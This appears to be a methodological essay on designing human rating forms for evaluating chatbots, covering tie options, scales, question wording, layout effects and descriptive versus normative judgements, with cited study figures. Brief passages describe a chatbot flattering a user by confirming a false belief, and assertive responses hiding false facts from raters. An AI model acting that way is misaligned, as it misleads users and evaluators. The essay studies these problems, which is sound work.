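Raters may also choose "unsure" because they can't judge the response. If a user gets the capital of Australia wrong, a rater who doesn't know it either might answer "unsure" to "Does this response correct the user's mistake?" Counting this as half a yes would be wrong, since the response may be clear to another rater. Separate options for "borderline" and "can't tell" would avoid the confusion. If a researcher drops the unsure answers, agreement on the rest will probably look better because the hardest judgements are gone.

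### What a tie option does to win rates

The table of retained information also applies to pairs, because the difference between two normally distributed impressions is itself normally distributed. In a forced choice, where the only options are A and B, the boundary is at zero. That is the best place for it when the chatbots are closely matched, and nobody has to set a threshold.

A tie option adds a threshold of a different kind. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper's model, from 1967, extends Bradley and Terry's by assuming that one response must seem better by some margin, h, before the rater names a winner:

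P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(qA − qB − h))

P(B chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(qB − qA − h))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A chosen) − P(B chosen)

With h at zero there are no ties, and the model is the same as Bradley and Terry's. With h at 0.69, two equally good responses produce each of the three answers a third of the time. Now take a pair in which A would win 80% of forced choices. With the same h, raters choose A 67% of the time, B 11% and "tie" 22%. The win rate then depends on what the researcher does with the ties:

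| Form and treatment of ties | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| No tie option | 80% |
| Ties dropped | 86% |
| Each tie counted as half a win | 78% |

A developer who adds a tie button and drops the ties could therefore see a chatbot's win rate rise by six points without any change to the chatbot. R. R. Davidson's 1970 model predicts no such rise because it assumes that a tie option takes votes from A and B in proportion to their shares, leaving the odds between them unchanged. Showing raters the same pairs with and without the tie option would test which assumption fits better. Either way, win rates from forms with different options can't be safely compared.

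The margin h also varies from rater to rater, so although it doesn't favour either response, tie rates depend partly on who is rating. Model raters can be especially reluctant to call a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons a tie, including pairs where both responses were poor. It named more winners than the study's other method, which scored each response separately, but it was no more accurate. When both the person and the method named a winner, GPT-4.1 matched the person's choice 2,298 times and reversed it 1,102 times (68% agreement), while the other method matched it 1,862 times and reversed it 817 times (70%).

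### How ties change agreement

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare six chatbots' responses to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. For the opening questions, raters agreed with one another 63% of the time when the researchers counted ties as an answer and 81% when they counted only votes for a winner. For the follow-ups, the figures were 67% and 82%.

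Part of the gap comes from chance. Zheng and colleagues put chance agreement with ties at 33%, which assumes that raters used all three options equally often. If the published counts are pairs of votes, 721 in all and 479 without a tie, then only about 21% of the votes were ties. Chance agreement would then be nearer 35%, and kappa would be about 0.43 with ties and 0.62 without them.

The remaining gap comes from which pairs were left. Dropping every pair of votes that includes a tie removes the cases where at least one rater saw little difference, and agreement is naturally higher on the clear cases. This is not the same as removing the tie button, because raters would then have had to choose a winner in the doubtful cases too. If those raters had guessed at random, agreement would have been about 71%:

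| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as a third answer | 63% | about 35% | about 0.43 |
| Dropped after voting | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| No tie option, raters guess instead (estimate) | about 71% | 50% | about 0.41 |

On this estimate, removing the tie button would raise raw agreement by eight points and leave kappa almost unchanged. The 81% is useful as a measure of how often two people agree when both have a preference, but it shouldn't be compared with the agreement rate from a forced choice.

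A tie option can also make a comparison more sensitive. In Thurstone's model, a forced choice between two closely matched chatbots keeps 64% of the information in the difference between them. If raters call 21% of pairs a tie, the share rises to about 75%, even after the researcher drops the ties from the test of which chatbot is better. A forced choice would need about 18% more comparisons for the same precision. These figures assume that raters look carefully before calling a tie. Wang and colleagues left the option out because they worried that raters would use it to avoid looking for small differences.

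### What "both bad" can and can't show

Raters can choose a tie when both responses are excellent or when both are terrible. Public leaderboards often separate these cases by offering four options: A, B, tie and both bad. The "both bad" option still gives less information about absolute quality than a yes-or-no question about each response would.

In the earlier worked example, raters would find 27% of one chatbot's responses unacceptable and 16% of the other's. If the failures are independent, both responses in a pair will be unacceptable only 4% of the time. When only one response is unacceptable, the rater votes for the other and the failure goes unrecorded. Prompts that are hard for both chatbots would raise the 4%, but a low rate of "both bad" votes is still poor evidence of how often either chatbot fails. Asking "Is this response acceptable?" about each response after the choice would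 give both failure rates, but would require two more answers per pair.

### Can raters say how much better?

A form can also ask how strongly the rater prefers one response. Four options (A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better, B much better) could keep up to 88% of the information in the difference between the responses. Six options, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, could keep up to 94%. Forms could reach these figures only if raters meant the same thing by "much better".

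Belz and Kow, in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), tested whether people express strength of preference consistently. They ran three pairs of experiments on computer-generated text: references to people in Wikipedia articles, wind forecasts, and descriptions of pictured furniture and faces. In each pair, one group scored single texts and another compared two texts by moving a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. The table gives agreement (Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings) and the number of statistically significant differences between systems found with each method.

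| Texts and quality | Agreement, scores | Agreement, sliders | Differences, scores | Differences, sliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 0.54 | 0.72 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 0.76 | 0.73 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 0.50 | 0.63 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
| Forecasts, readability | 0.53 | 0.54 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
| Pictures, clarity | 0.47 | 0.57 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
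| Pictures, fluency | 0.68 | 0.65 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

Comparing raised agreement on clarity every time but made little difference to agreement on fluency. The counts of differences make the comparison sliders look better than they are, because people made 2.5 times as many comparisons as ratings for the forecasts and 3.5 times as many for the pictures. Only the Wikipedia experiments had equal numbers, with 300 of each, and the sliders did better there on clarity and slightly worse on fluency. People who repeated their Wikipedia judgements were also more consistent on clarity with the sliders (0.69 against 0.53), but no more consistent on fluency (0.71 against 0.72).

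Belz and Kow conclude that people can express the strength of a preference consistently, partly because raters' average slider positions differed less than their average scores in most of the experiments. This evidence is weaker for the forecasts and pictures, where every system was compared with every other, so preferences in opposite directions largely cancel out. A rater who always moved the slider twice as far as everyone else could still have much the same average. The Wikipedia comparisons were a better test because every text was compared with the human-written original. There, raters' averages differed significantly on fluency but not on clarity.

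None of the experiments included a plain choice without a strength rating, so they can't show what the sliders added. The agreement on clarity may have come entirely from seeing two texts together. Wang and colleagues' reward models are better evidence that strength ratings are useful, at least for training.

### Ranking more than two responses

A rater who ranks k responses gives a preference for each of k(k − 1)/2 pairs: three for three responses, six for four and 36 for nine. These preferences are not independent, because a rater who places A above B and B above C has also placed A above C. Nine responses can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, whereas 36 independent choices would have about 69 billion possible outcomes.

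A single mistake by the rater can also affect several pairs. A rater who overlooks a false statement in A may place it too high against all eight of its rivals. In Thurstone's model, with nine responses of about equal quality, A's eight results contain only as much information as 2.4 independent comparisons, and all 36 pairs in the ranking contain as much as about 11. Ranking still saves reading, because the rater reads nine responses instead of the 22 needed for 11 separate comparisons. But a researcher who treats the 36 pairs as independent will report far too much certainty. The same dependence affected InstructGPT's training. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together.

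In best-worst scaling, the rater picks only the best and the worst response in a set instead of ranking them all. With four responses, these two picks determine the order within five of the six pairs. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) tried this method on responses from three chatbots to 50 Reddit conversations. Raters were asked to rank the responses from best to worst, which with three responses is equivalent to picking the best and the worst.

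Four groups of 40 crowdworkers each used a different method to rate the responses. One group ranked them, and another scored them from 1 to 6. The other two scored them relative to a human-written response, whose own score was fixed at 100 for one group and calculated by a formula for the other. The table shows how consistent the raters were, where 1 is perfect, and how long they took.

| Method | Readability | Coherence | Average time |
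|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 32.5 minutes |
| Score from 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 33 minutes |
| Score relative to a fixed 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 42.8 minutes |
| Score relative to a calculated number | 0.83 | 0.81 | 43 minutes |

Ranking was about as consistent as the six-point scale and took about as long. It scored higher on a stricter measure of consistency that also drops when some raters are harsher than others (0.75 against 0.59 for readability and 0.80 against 0.77 for coherence). But rankings can't show whether a rater is harsh, because every rater has to assign a first, second and third place.

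All these figures probably describe the pooled judgements of 40 people, because most were lower when Santhanam and Shaikh analysed smaller groups. If so, a single rater's reliability for readability, estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula, is only about 0.07 for ranking and 0.32 for scores relative to a fixed 100.

Scoring against a fixed reference was the most consistent method, but it may not have measured readability and coherence separately. Scores for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.79 under this method, compared with 0.5 for ranking and 0.1 for the six-point scale. People may have formed one general impression and given almost the same number twice, or stayed close to the 100 they had just seen. Either habit could raise agreement without making the scores more informative. The 0.95 is the only figure in the table that the researchers mark as not statistically significant.

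### What each added option gains and costs

A researcher can merge answers into fewer categories after collecting them, but can't split them into more. Five grades can become "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and strong and slight preferences can become plain choices, but a forced choice can't show which pairs the rater thought were equal. This is a reason to offer slightly more options than the main analysis needs. But the merged answers may not match what raters would have said with fewer options, because a rater who gave a response 3 out of 5 might not have called it "acceptable".

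| Addition | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A third grade for one response | Up to 17 points more information | A second boundary for raters to place differently |
| Fourth and fifth grades | Up to 11 points more between them | Lower raw agreement, and possibly more noise |
| "Unsure" | Shows which responses raters can't judge | Mixes borderline responses with missing knowledge |
| "Tie" | Fewer guesses between similar responses | Win rates that depend on how the researcher treats ties |
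| "Both bad" | Some evidence about absolute quality | Misses a bad response paired with an acceptable one |
| Strength of preference | Separates narrow wins from clear ones | Raters may use "much better" differently |
| More responses to rank | More comparisons for the same reading | Related errors, and more text to keep in mind |

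## How question wording changes the answers

Rewording a question can change the answers even when the answer options stay the same. Smith and colleagues took their pairwise questions from *ACUTE-EVAL*, in which Li, Weston and Roller (2019) tried 13 wordings on crowdworkers to find the ones that produced the most agreement.

### Thirteen wordings, about 20 answers each

Workers read two conversations side by side and judged one speaker in each. One was a person and the other a weak chatbot that tended to repeat itself. Li and colleagues picked one pair of conversations for each of their two tasks, choosing pairs in which the person ought to win, and collected about 20 answers to each wording.

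Agreement here is the share of workers who chose the more popular speaker. This share can't fall below 50% and is usually higher than the rate at which two raters agree. If 81.5% of workers choose the same speaker, two workers picked at random will agree about 70% of the time. The table covers eight of the 13 wordings, and its confidence intervals assume exactly 20 answers to each.

| Question | Agreement | 95% confidence interval |
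|---|---|---|
| Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation? | 87.5% | 67–96% |
| Which speaker is more engaging to talk to? | 82.5% | 61–93% |
| If one is interesting and one is boring, who is more interesting? (shortened) | 86.7% | 66–96% |
| Which speaker is more interesting to talk to? | 81.5% | 60–93% |
| Who would you rather talk to for fun? | 70.8% | 49–86% |
| Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% | 48–85% |
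| Which speaker sounds more human? | 76.9% | 55–90% |
| If one is human and one is a bot, which is human? (shortened) | 71.4% | 49–86% |

Li and colleagues conclude that poor phrasing leads to much lower agreement, citing the 17-point gap between the best and worst questions about interest. With only 20 answers per question, the data are too few to establish this. A gap that large between two questions has a p-value of about 0.18, before accounting for the choice of the highest and lowest of four. If all four questions had the same true agreement, the highest and lowest would still differ this much about half the time.

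Choosing the best of the four wordings by its score also inflates that score. If the true agreement were 77% for all four, the highest score would still average about 87%, which is what the winning question got. Confirming a real difference between 87% and 70% would take about 88 answers per wording. It would also take many pairs of conversations, since a wording that works well on one pair may not work well on another.

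The low score for "more boring" could still be real. Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read survey questions and found that negative words such as "bad" took longer to process than positive ones (*Why are negative questions difficult to answer?*). Workers looking for the better speaker might also miss that the question asks for the worse one. If 19% of them made this mistake, agreement would fall from 81.5% to 69.6%.

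### Why the most agreed-upon wording may not be the best

Li and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement doesn't guarantee that workers read a question as intended. Workers would agree almost perfectly on which conversation is longer, but their answers wouldn't show which speaker is interesting. When workers must choose between interesting and boring, they also have to suppose that one speaker is boring, though both may be good company. And since the test pairs compared a person with a repetitive chatbot, the winning wordings may be the ones that made repetition easiest to notice, which would be little help in choosing between two fluent assistants.

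Raters can be consistent and still answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a critique of training on human feedback, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could give the same answers every time, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem.

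Rater consistency can be misleading. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, where people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher, and removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They infer that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. Part of the difference may come from how consistency is calculated, though, because a rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and also very harsh.

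Asking about a different quality can change the answers more than rewording a question about the same one. Li and colleagues also compared people with a chatbot that could look things up in Wikipedia. People won 62% of comparisons on which speaker was more engaging, but only 47% on which was more knowledgeable. Both results could be correct, so a developer who asked only one of the questions would miss how the chatbot compared on the other quality.

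### Yes-saying and negated questions

Some people tend to say yes whatever the question. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or yes-saying, and test for it by asking one group a question and another group its opposite. Suppose 60% of people think a text is clear, 40% think it is unclear, and a tenth of the people holding each opinion would say yes to anything. Then 64% will say yes to "Is it clear?" and 46% to "Is it unclear?" The two rates add up to 110%, and the extra ten points come from yes-saying.

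Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) review the classic experiments in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*. In 1967 O'Neill compared statements such as "Advertising results in better products for the public" with versions that said "poorer products". For most items, people were more likely to agree with the positive version than to disagree with the negative one. In 1974 Falthzik and Jolson compared statements such as "Unit pricing is beneficial to a majority of consumers" with versions that added "not", and found the same tendency for seven of the 12. This is stronger evidence of yes-saying than O'Neill's result, because someone who thinks advertising makes products neither better nor poorer can consistently disagree with both of O'Neill's versions, while unit pricing must either benefit most consumers or not.

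The direction of a yes-or-no question matters a great deal when raters are looking for a rare fault. Suppose 2% of responses contain a false statement, and raters say yes automatically 5% of the time but otherwise answer correctly. If the question is "Does this response contain a false statement?", they will flag 6.9% of responses, and about 70% of those flags will be wrong. If it is "Is this response free of false statements?", they will report faults in 1.9% of responses, close to the true 2%. The second version misses one fault in 20, so a developer who wants to catch every fault might prefer the first.

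### Forbidding and not allowing

The best-known experiment on opposite questions found a bias towards no. In 1941 Donald Rugg published the results of asking one group of Americans whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy and another whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic, CBS News's director of surveys, reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Each group had about 1,300 people, according to Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh in *Hoe makkelijk is een niet moeilijke tekst?*, so chance can't explain the 21-point gap.

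Frankovic suggests that "forbid" is a strong word, while "allow" may imply approval, and that people without firm views endorse neither. In the threshold model from earlier, this means people must find a speech more acceptable to say it should be allowed than to say it should not be forbidden. The two thresholds are about 0.57 standard deviations apart, and roughly a fifth of people fall between them.

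A shift that large could change which chatbot appears better. In the earlier example, the two chatbots had yes rates of 72.6% and 84.1%. Raising the threshold by 0.57 lowers these to about 51% and 66.5%. The better chatbot is still ahead if raters answer the same question about both. But if one team tests the worse chatbot with the lenient wording and another tests the better one with the strict wording, the worse chatbot will appear to win by 72.6% to 66.5%.

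Correcting for the wording afterwards isn't practical because the size of its effect varies so much. Frankovic describes a 1989 New Zealand survey in which 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. In an American survey the same year, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it, which is no real difference.

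### Positive and negative questions about texts

The experiments by Kamoen and colleagues are closer to judging a chatbot, because people rated texts they had just read. The researchers analysed 12 experiments with 1,619 people, on texts ranging from a magazine for people with epilepsy to a credit card advertisement. Random thirds of the readers answered a positive question ("The text is personal"), a negative one ("The text is impersonal") or a scale running between the two words, except in one experiment that left out the third version. Readers gave 5- or 7-point ratings rather than yes-or-no answers.

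Readers judged the texts more favorably when the question was worded negatively. For "impersonal", the difference averaged 0.59 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations of the answers within an experiment. This is as large as the gap in quality between the two chatbots in the worked example. The difference varied between experiments, and Kamoen and colleagues expect it to fall between −0.45 and 1.63 points in 80% of new experiments.

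The effect was statistically reliable for five of the 13 word pairs. The other eight included interesting and uninteresting, fascinating and boring, and clear and unclear. But the average answer was kinder with the negative wording for all 13 pairs, and the differences for those eight ranged from 0.14 to 0.32 points. The effect seems more likely to be general and often small than to exist for only five pairs.

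One reason for the asymmetry is that a text can be neither interesting nor boring. In *Absolutely relative or relatively absolute?*, Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues (2011) distinguish words like "large" and "small", which leave a middle ground, from words like "bent" and "straight", where anything that isn't one is the other. They hoped this distinction would predict which survey questions are sensitive to wording, and asked 173 people whether phrases such as "almost clear" and "fully clear" sounded natural. The answers for the same word changed from sentence to sentence, so the researchers couldn't reliably sort survey words into the two types.

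The distinction is still useful for writing yes-or-no questions. "Does this response correct the user's mistake?" leaves little middle ground, so a no means much the same as a yes to "Does it leave the mistake uncorrected?" "Is this response interesting?" leaves more, so a no doesn't show that the rater found the response boring.

### Question order and the layout of the form

Answers can also depend on what else is on the form. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, randomly assigning each person to one of five form layouts. Each layout produced about 9,000 hate speech labels and about 9,000 offensive language labels.

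| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

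The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. On the other layouts, people had to answer a separate question about each label, but on this one they could tick a single box and move on. Forms on which raters either mark a chatbot's response as engaging or leave it unmarked, as Smith and colleagues' workers did, may also produce fewer labels. An unmarked response could mean that the rater said no or never considered the question.

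Reversing the order of the two questions about each tweet only reduced the share of hate-speech labels from 29.6% to 28.2%. Kern and colleagues report this drop as statistically significant. However, each person labelled about 50 tweets, and if labels from the same person were correlated at even 0.1, the margin of error would be about three points. The 6.7-point difference between the lowest and highest rates of hate speech is much harder to attribute to chance.

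Kern and colleagues cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that found a larger effect of order. People labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. They may have wanted to register disapproval, and had less reason to use the stronger label once they had called a tweet offensive. Labels for offensive language went slightly the other way, at 33.8% when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that people's labels also changed with the order in which they saw the texts.

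Kern and colleagues then trained a language model on the labels from each layout. The models did not do best on labels from their own layout, as they should have if each had learned a distinct idea of hate speech. The layout seems to have changed how readily people applied a label more than what they understood it to mean.

### Asking about "you" and asking about "people"

Social media companies have long surveyed users about individual posts and used the answers to help rank what people see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people representing seven large platforms. Several participants said that asking users whether a post made them angry often produced significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger people in general. They said the same of "Do you like this post?"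 and "Is this post good for the world?" The report is evidence that practitioners are familiar with the effect, but it gives no figures for the effect's size.

In each pair, the first question is about the user's own reaction, and the second calls for a prediction or a judgement about others. A user may enjoy a post that would infuriate most readers. Survey researchers sometimes ask about other people deliberately, because respondents may find it easier to say that "people" would react badly than to admit that they would themselves. A chatbot developer who asks "Was this response helpful to you?" shouldn't expect the same answers as one who asks whether it would help most users.

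Participants also found it hard to get answers below 4 on five-point scales, partly because a standard like "worth your time" is easy to meet. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering "not good" and then four levels of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding". When nearly every response is acceptable, a yes-or-no question could likewise ask whether a response is excellent.

Several platforms have tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. This is a better test than agreement alone, because it compares the answers with something outside the survey. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could abuse this method by searching for an innocuous question to justify a controversial decision it already wanted to make.

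### Which effects disappear in a comparison

A pairwise question removes wording effects that shift the threshold for answering yes, because that threshold cancels out when one rater compares two responses. It also removes yes-saying, because the rater picks a response instead of answering yes or no, but some raters may favour whichever response comes first.

| Change | Yes-or-no question | Pairwise question |
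|---|---|---|
| Raters say yes more readily | Yes rates rise | No effect |
| "Acceptable" becomes "excellent" | Yes rates fall | Cancels if both responses are held to the same higher standard |
| "Interesting" becomes "boring" | A no to one isn't a yes to the other | The answers should reverse, but some raters may misread the question |
| "You" becomes "people" | The question is about something else | The question is about something else |
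| An earlier question mentions a fault | Raters may look for the fault | Raters may look for it in both responses and choose differently |

Question wording changes the answers when it changes what raters look for or how much weight they give it. If one response is longer and the other is more accurate, a question that draws attention to accuracy helps only the more accurate one. Raters may also choose an option labeled "both bad" more readily than one labeled "both unacceptable".

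### Recent experiments

Experiments that change only the question and keep the assistant responses the same are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. Survey researchers have noticed the gap. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat collecting preferences for training as a kind of survey and conclude that current practice falls short of survey standards, including the standard that questions measure what they are supposed to.

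Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the wording of pairwise questions in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people the rules of a simple delivery video game, showed them pairs of routes, and asked each of three groups a different question: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly towards the route that had scored more points so far. Asking about decision-making had no statistically significant effect.

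In a second version of the game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers tried the question about decisions again and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question significantly shifted choices towards the standard the researchers intended, but the new one significantly shifted them towards a different standard. Only nine or ten people saw each wording, so a couple of unusual players could have produced shifts like these. Explicitly teaching people how to judge the routes had clearer effects in the original game, which suggests that instructions may matter more than the final question.

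*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to ordinary chatbot use. Participants judged responses to people who had described a dispute, along with versions rewritten to be more receptive, on two measures of preference labelled "listen" and "advice". For rewrites of comments by people, the estimated preference was 1.00 on "listen" and 0.99 on "advice". When the asker was in the wrong, the estimates were 1.17 and 1.09 for rewrites of comments by people, but 0.28 and 0.26 for rewrites of responses by models. The estimates differed far more by who had written the original than by which question participants answered. However, if the same participants answered both questions, they may have repeated their first answer.

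Ghafouri and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts being rated, not the wording of the question. Raters scored the harmfulness of pairs of prompts with roughly the same meaning, and 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request for a plan to maximise its power. The researchers attribute such gaps to wording, but no rater in this dataset scored the same prompt twice, so ordinary inconsistency could explain many of them.

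Any experiment that gives one person two wordings also needs a second group that answers the same version twice, as people did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Only changes beyond that group's rate can be attributed to the wording.

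## Asking what a response did and asking whether it was wanted

A rater can be asked whether a response agreed with the user, whether it should have agreed, or whether the rater would want a response like it. The first question is descriptive, the second is normative (about right and wrong), and the third is about the rater's own wishes. The same response can get different verdicts on these questions.

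### One response, three answers

Suppose the user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia gets two responses. One congratulates them on choosing the capital and warmly describes three museums. The other explains that the capital is Canberra and recommends one museum in Sydney.

| Question | Response that agrees | Response that corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Does it agree that Sydney is the capital? | Yes | No |
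| Is what it tells the user about the capital acceptable? | No | Yes |
| Which one does the user prefer? | This one | |

The user sees nothing wrong with the first response and enjoys it more. A rater who shares the user's mistake can still answer the descriptive question correctly, because the agreement is in the text, but will get the normative question wrong. A yes to the descriptive question becomes a criticism only when we add that Canberra is Australia's capital and that chatbots shouldn't confirm false beliefs, since agreeing would have been right if the user had named Canberra.

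Asking whether a response was wanted is also ambiguous. This user wants this particular response but would probably say no to "Do you want a chatbot to agree with you when you're wrong?" A response can also be acceptable but unwanted, such as one that spends four paragraphs on the history of Canberra.

Some questions mix description and judgement. ABC-Eval's label for contradicting an earlier statement is descriptive, but its label for reacting appropriately to emotions depends on what the rater thinks is appropriate.

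### Judging facts and judging violations

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it is safe to collect only descriptive answers and let a rule turn them into verdicts. It used four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, Mechanical Turk workers judged 2,000 photographs or comments from existing datasets.

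One group of workers answered yes or no for each of three features without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation whenever a worker answered yes for at least one. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Twenty workers from each group judged every item. Since each code banned exactly those three features, the two methods should have produced the same violations.

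The factual answers implied more violations in all four datasets. Zewe's MIT News report on the study gives the average gap as 8 percentage points for clothing and 20 for dogs, while Balagopalan and colleagues put the low end at about 10. These averages count the size of the gap on each item but not its direction, so chance inflates them. Even if both groups had answered the same question, their yes rates would have differed by about 8 points on an item that 10% of people flag, and by about 13 points on one that divides people evenly. An average that includes direction is more reliable, and it was under 8 points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs.

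The researchers also asked a third group the factual questions but told them the purpose of the judgement, such as deciding whether the clothes could be worn in an office. The violations implied by this group's answers still differed significantly from the normative group's, so missing context doesn't explain the gap.

Part of the difference may come from asking three questions instead of one. If workers wrongly say yes to 5% of questions about innocent items, they will give at least one false yes 14% of the time when asked three. This can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptive group also reported 11 of the 12 features more often. However, the normative group selected features from a list, and Kern and colleagues found that people apply fewer labels when they can tick boxes than when they must answer a question about each label.

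Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong answer could harm somebody. In the threshold model, this means they need stronger evidence before saying yes. If half of the descriptive group flags an item, raising the threshold by 0.47 standard deviations would cut that share to 32%, a drop about as large as the gaps for meals and dogs. By Landy's formula, with a d′ of 1, a rater would raise the threshold that far if a false accusation seemed 1.6 times as bad as a missed violation, so a modest reluctance to accuse would be enough to produce gaps of this size. Oddly, though, the gaps were largest for meals and dogs, where the harm to a person is less obvious than with clothing or comments.

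The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted the normative group's verdicts. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often. Their accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. Calling these models too harsh assumes that direct verdicts are correct, and the researchers consider it an open question whether people should settle the facts first.

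### What carries over to chatbot responses

Most of the items were photographs, and none were chatbot responses. Many of the features were matters of degree, such as whether a dog is large. Raters have much less room to give the benefit of the doubt on a question such as "Does this response say that Sydney is the capital?"

The online comments are the closest match, and they showed the weakest effect. The two groups differed significantly on only 3.5% of comments, compared with 37.8% of meals. Chance alone could produce 3.5% at the 5% significance level, so this result isn't evidence that workers treated any particular comment differently. The evidence for an effect on comments is the small but consistent average gap between the groups.

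The direction could reverse for chatbots. A worker who condemns a comment is accusing its writer, but a harsh judgment can't take away a chatbot's job or home, and the person at risk from a bad response is usually the user. Raters might then be stricter about whether a response is acceptable than about whether it has a fault. The experiment does show that a developer can't assume that applying a rule to a checklist of features will produce the same verdicts people give when asked directly. Collecting both kinds of answer for a few hundred responses would show the size and direction of the gap.

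### Which errors an overall score misses

Raters can only mark down errors they notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared specific yes-or-no questions with overall scores on 900 texts, most of them chatbot responses and the rest written by people. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten faults each text had, including false facts, repetition, refusing a reasonable request and misrepresenting information in the user's message. A different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Both groups saw two texts at a time, but the second group scored each one rather than choosing between them.

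The researchers then estimated how much each fault lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. False facts and misrepresented information lowered it much less. Hosking and colleagues take this to mean that a single score hides these errors. Four faults had no estimated effect, but they were too rare for this result to mean much.

The low weight for false facts has two possible causes. The people giving scores may not have noticed or cared about false facts, or the workers marking errors may have marked the wrong responses, which would hide any effect. The second explanation is hard to dismiss given how well the workers agreed. Their agreement on false facts was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues call good. But AC1 stays high when one answer is rare, and it would also be 0.64 if every worker had flagged just under 16% of responses at random. Under the researchers' rule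 for combining four workers' answers, random flagging at that rate would mark 6.6% of responses as false, close to the actual figure of about 6%. The workers may have done better than guessing, but we can't tell from these figures.

General impressions also seem to have affected the specific answers. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also marked them more often as false or self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt.

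### Confident writing hides mistakes

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told chatbots to write in a cautious or an assertive style. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out responses that workers marked as refusals.

| Style | False facts, workers | False facts, researchers | Misrepresents the request, workers | Misrepresents the request, researchers |
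|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the writing became more assertive, workers reported fewer false facts, while the researchers found more. Even if every worker's flag was correct, workers caught at most about a fifth of the false facts in ordinary responses and less than a tenth in assertive ones. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 responses per style, so assertive responses may not contain more errors than cautious ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But neither problem could easily explain why workers flagged false facts in 2.2% of assertive responses and the researchers found them in 24.6%.

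These workers were answering an explicit yes-or-no question about false facts, and their instructions were to check Wikipedia or Google. Asking about errors doesn't help much if raters don't check for them. A pairwise question wouldn't solve the problem either, because an assertive style makes only one of the two responses look better.

Responses that seemed more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this correlation may arise because being good makes a response sound more confident.

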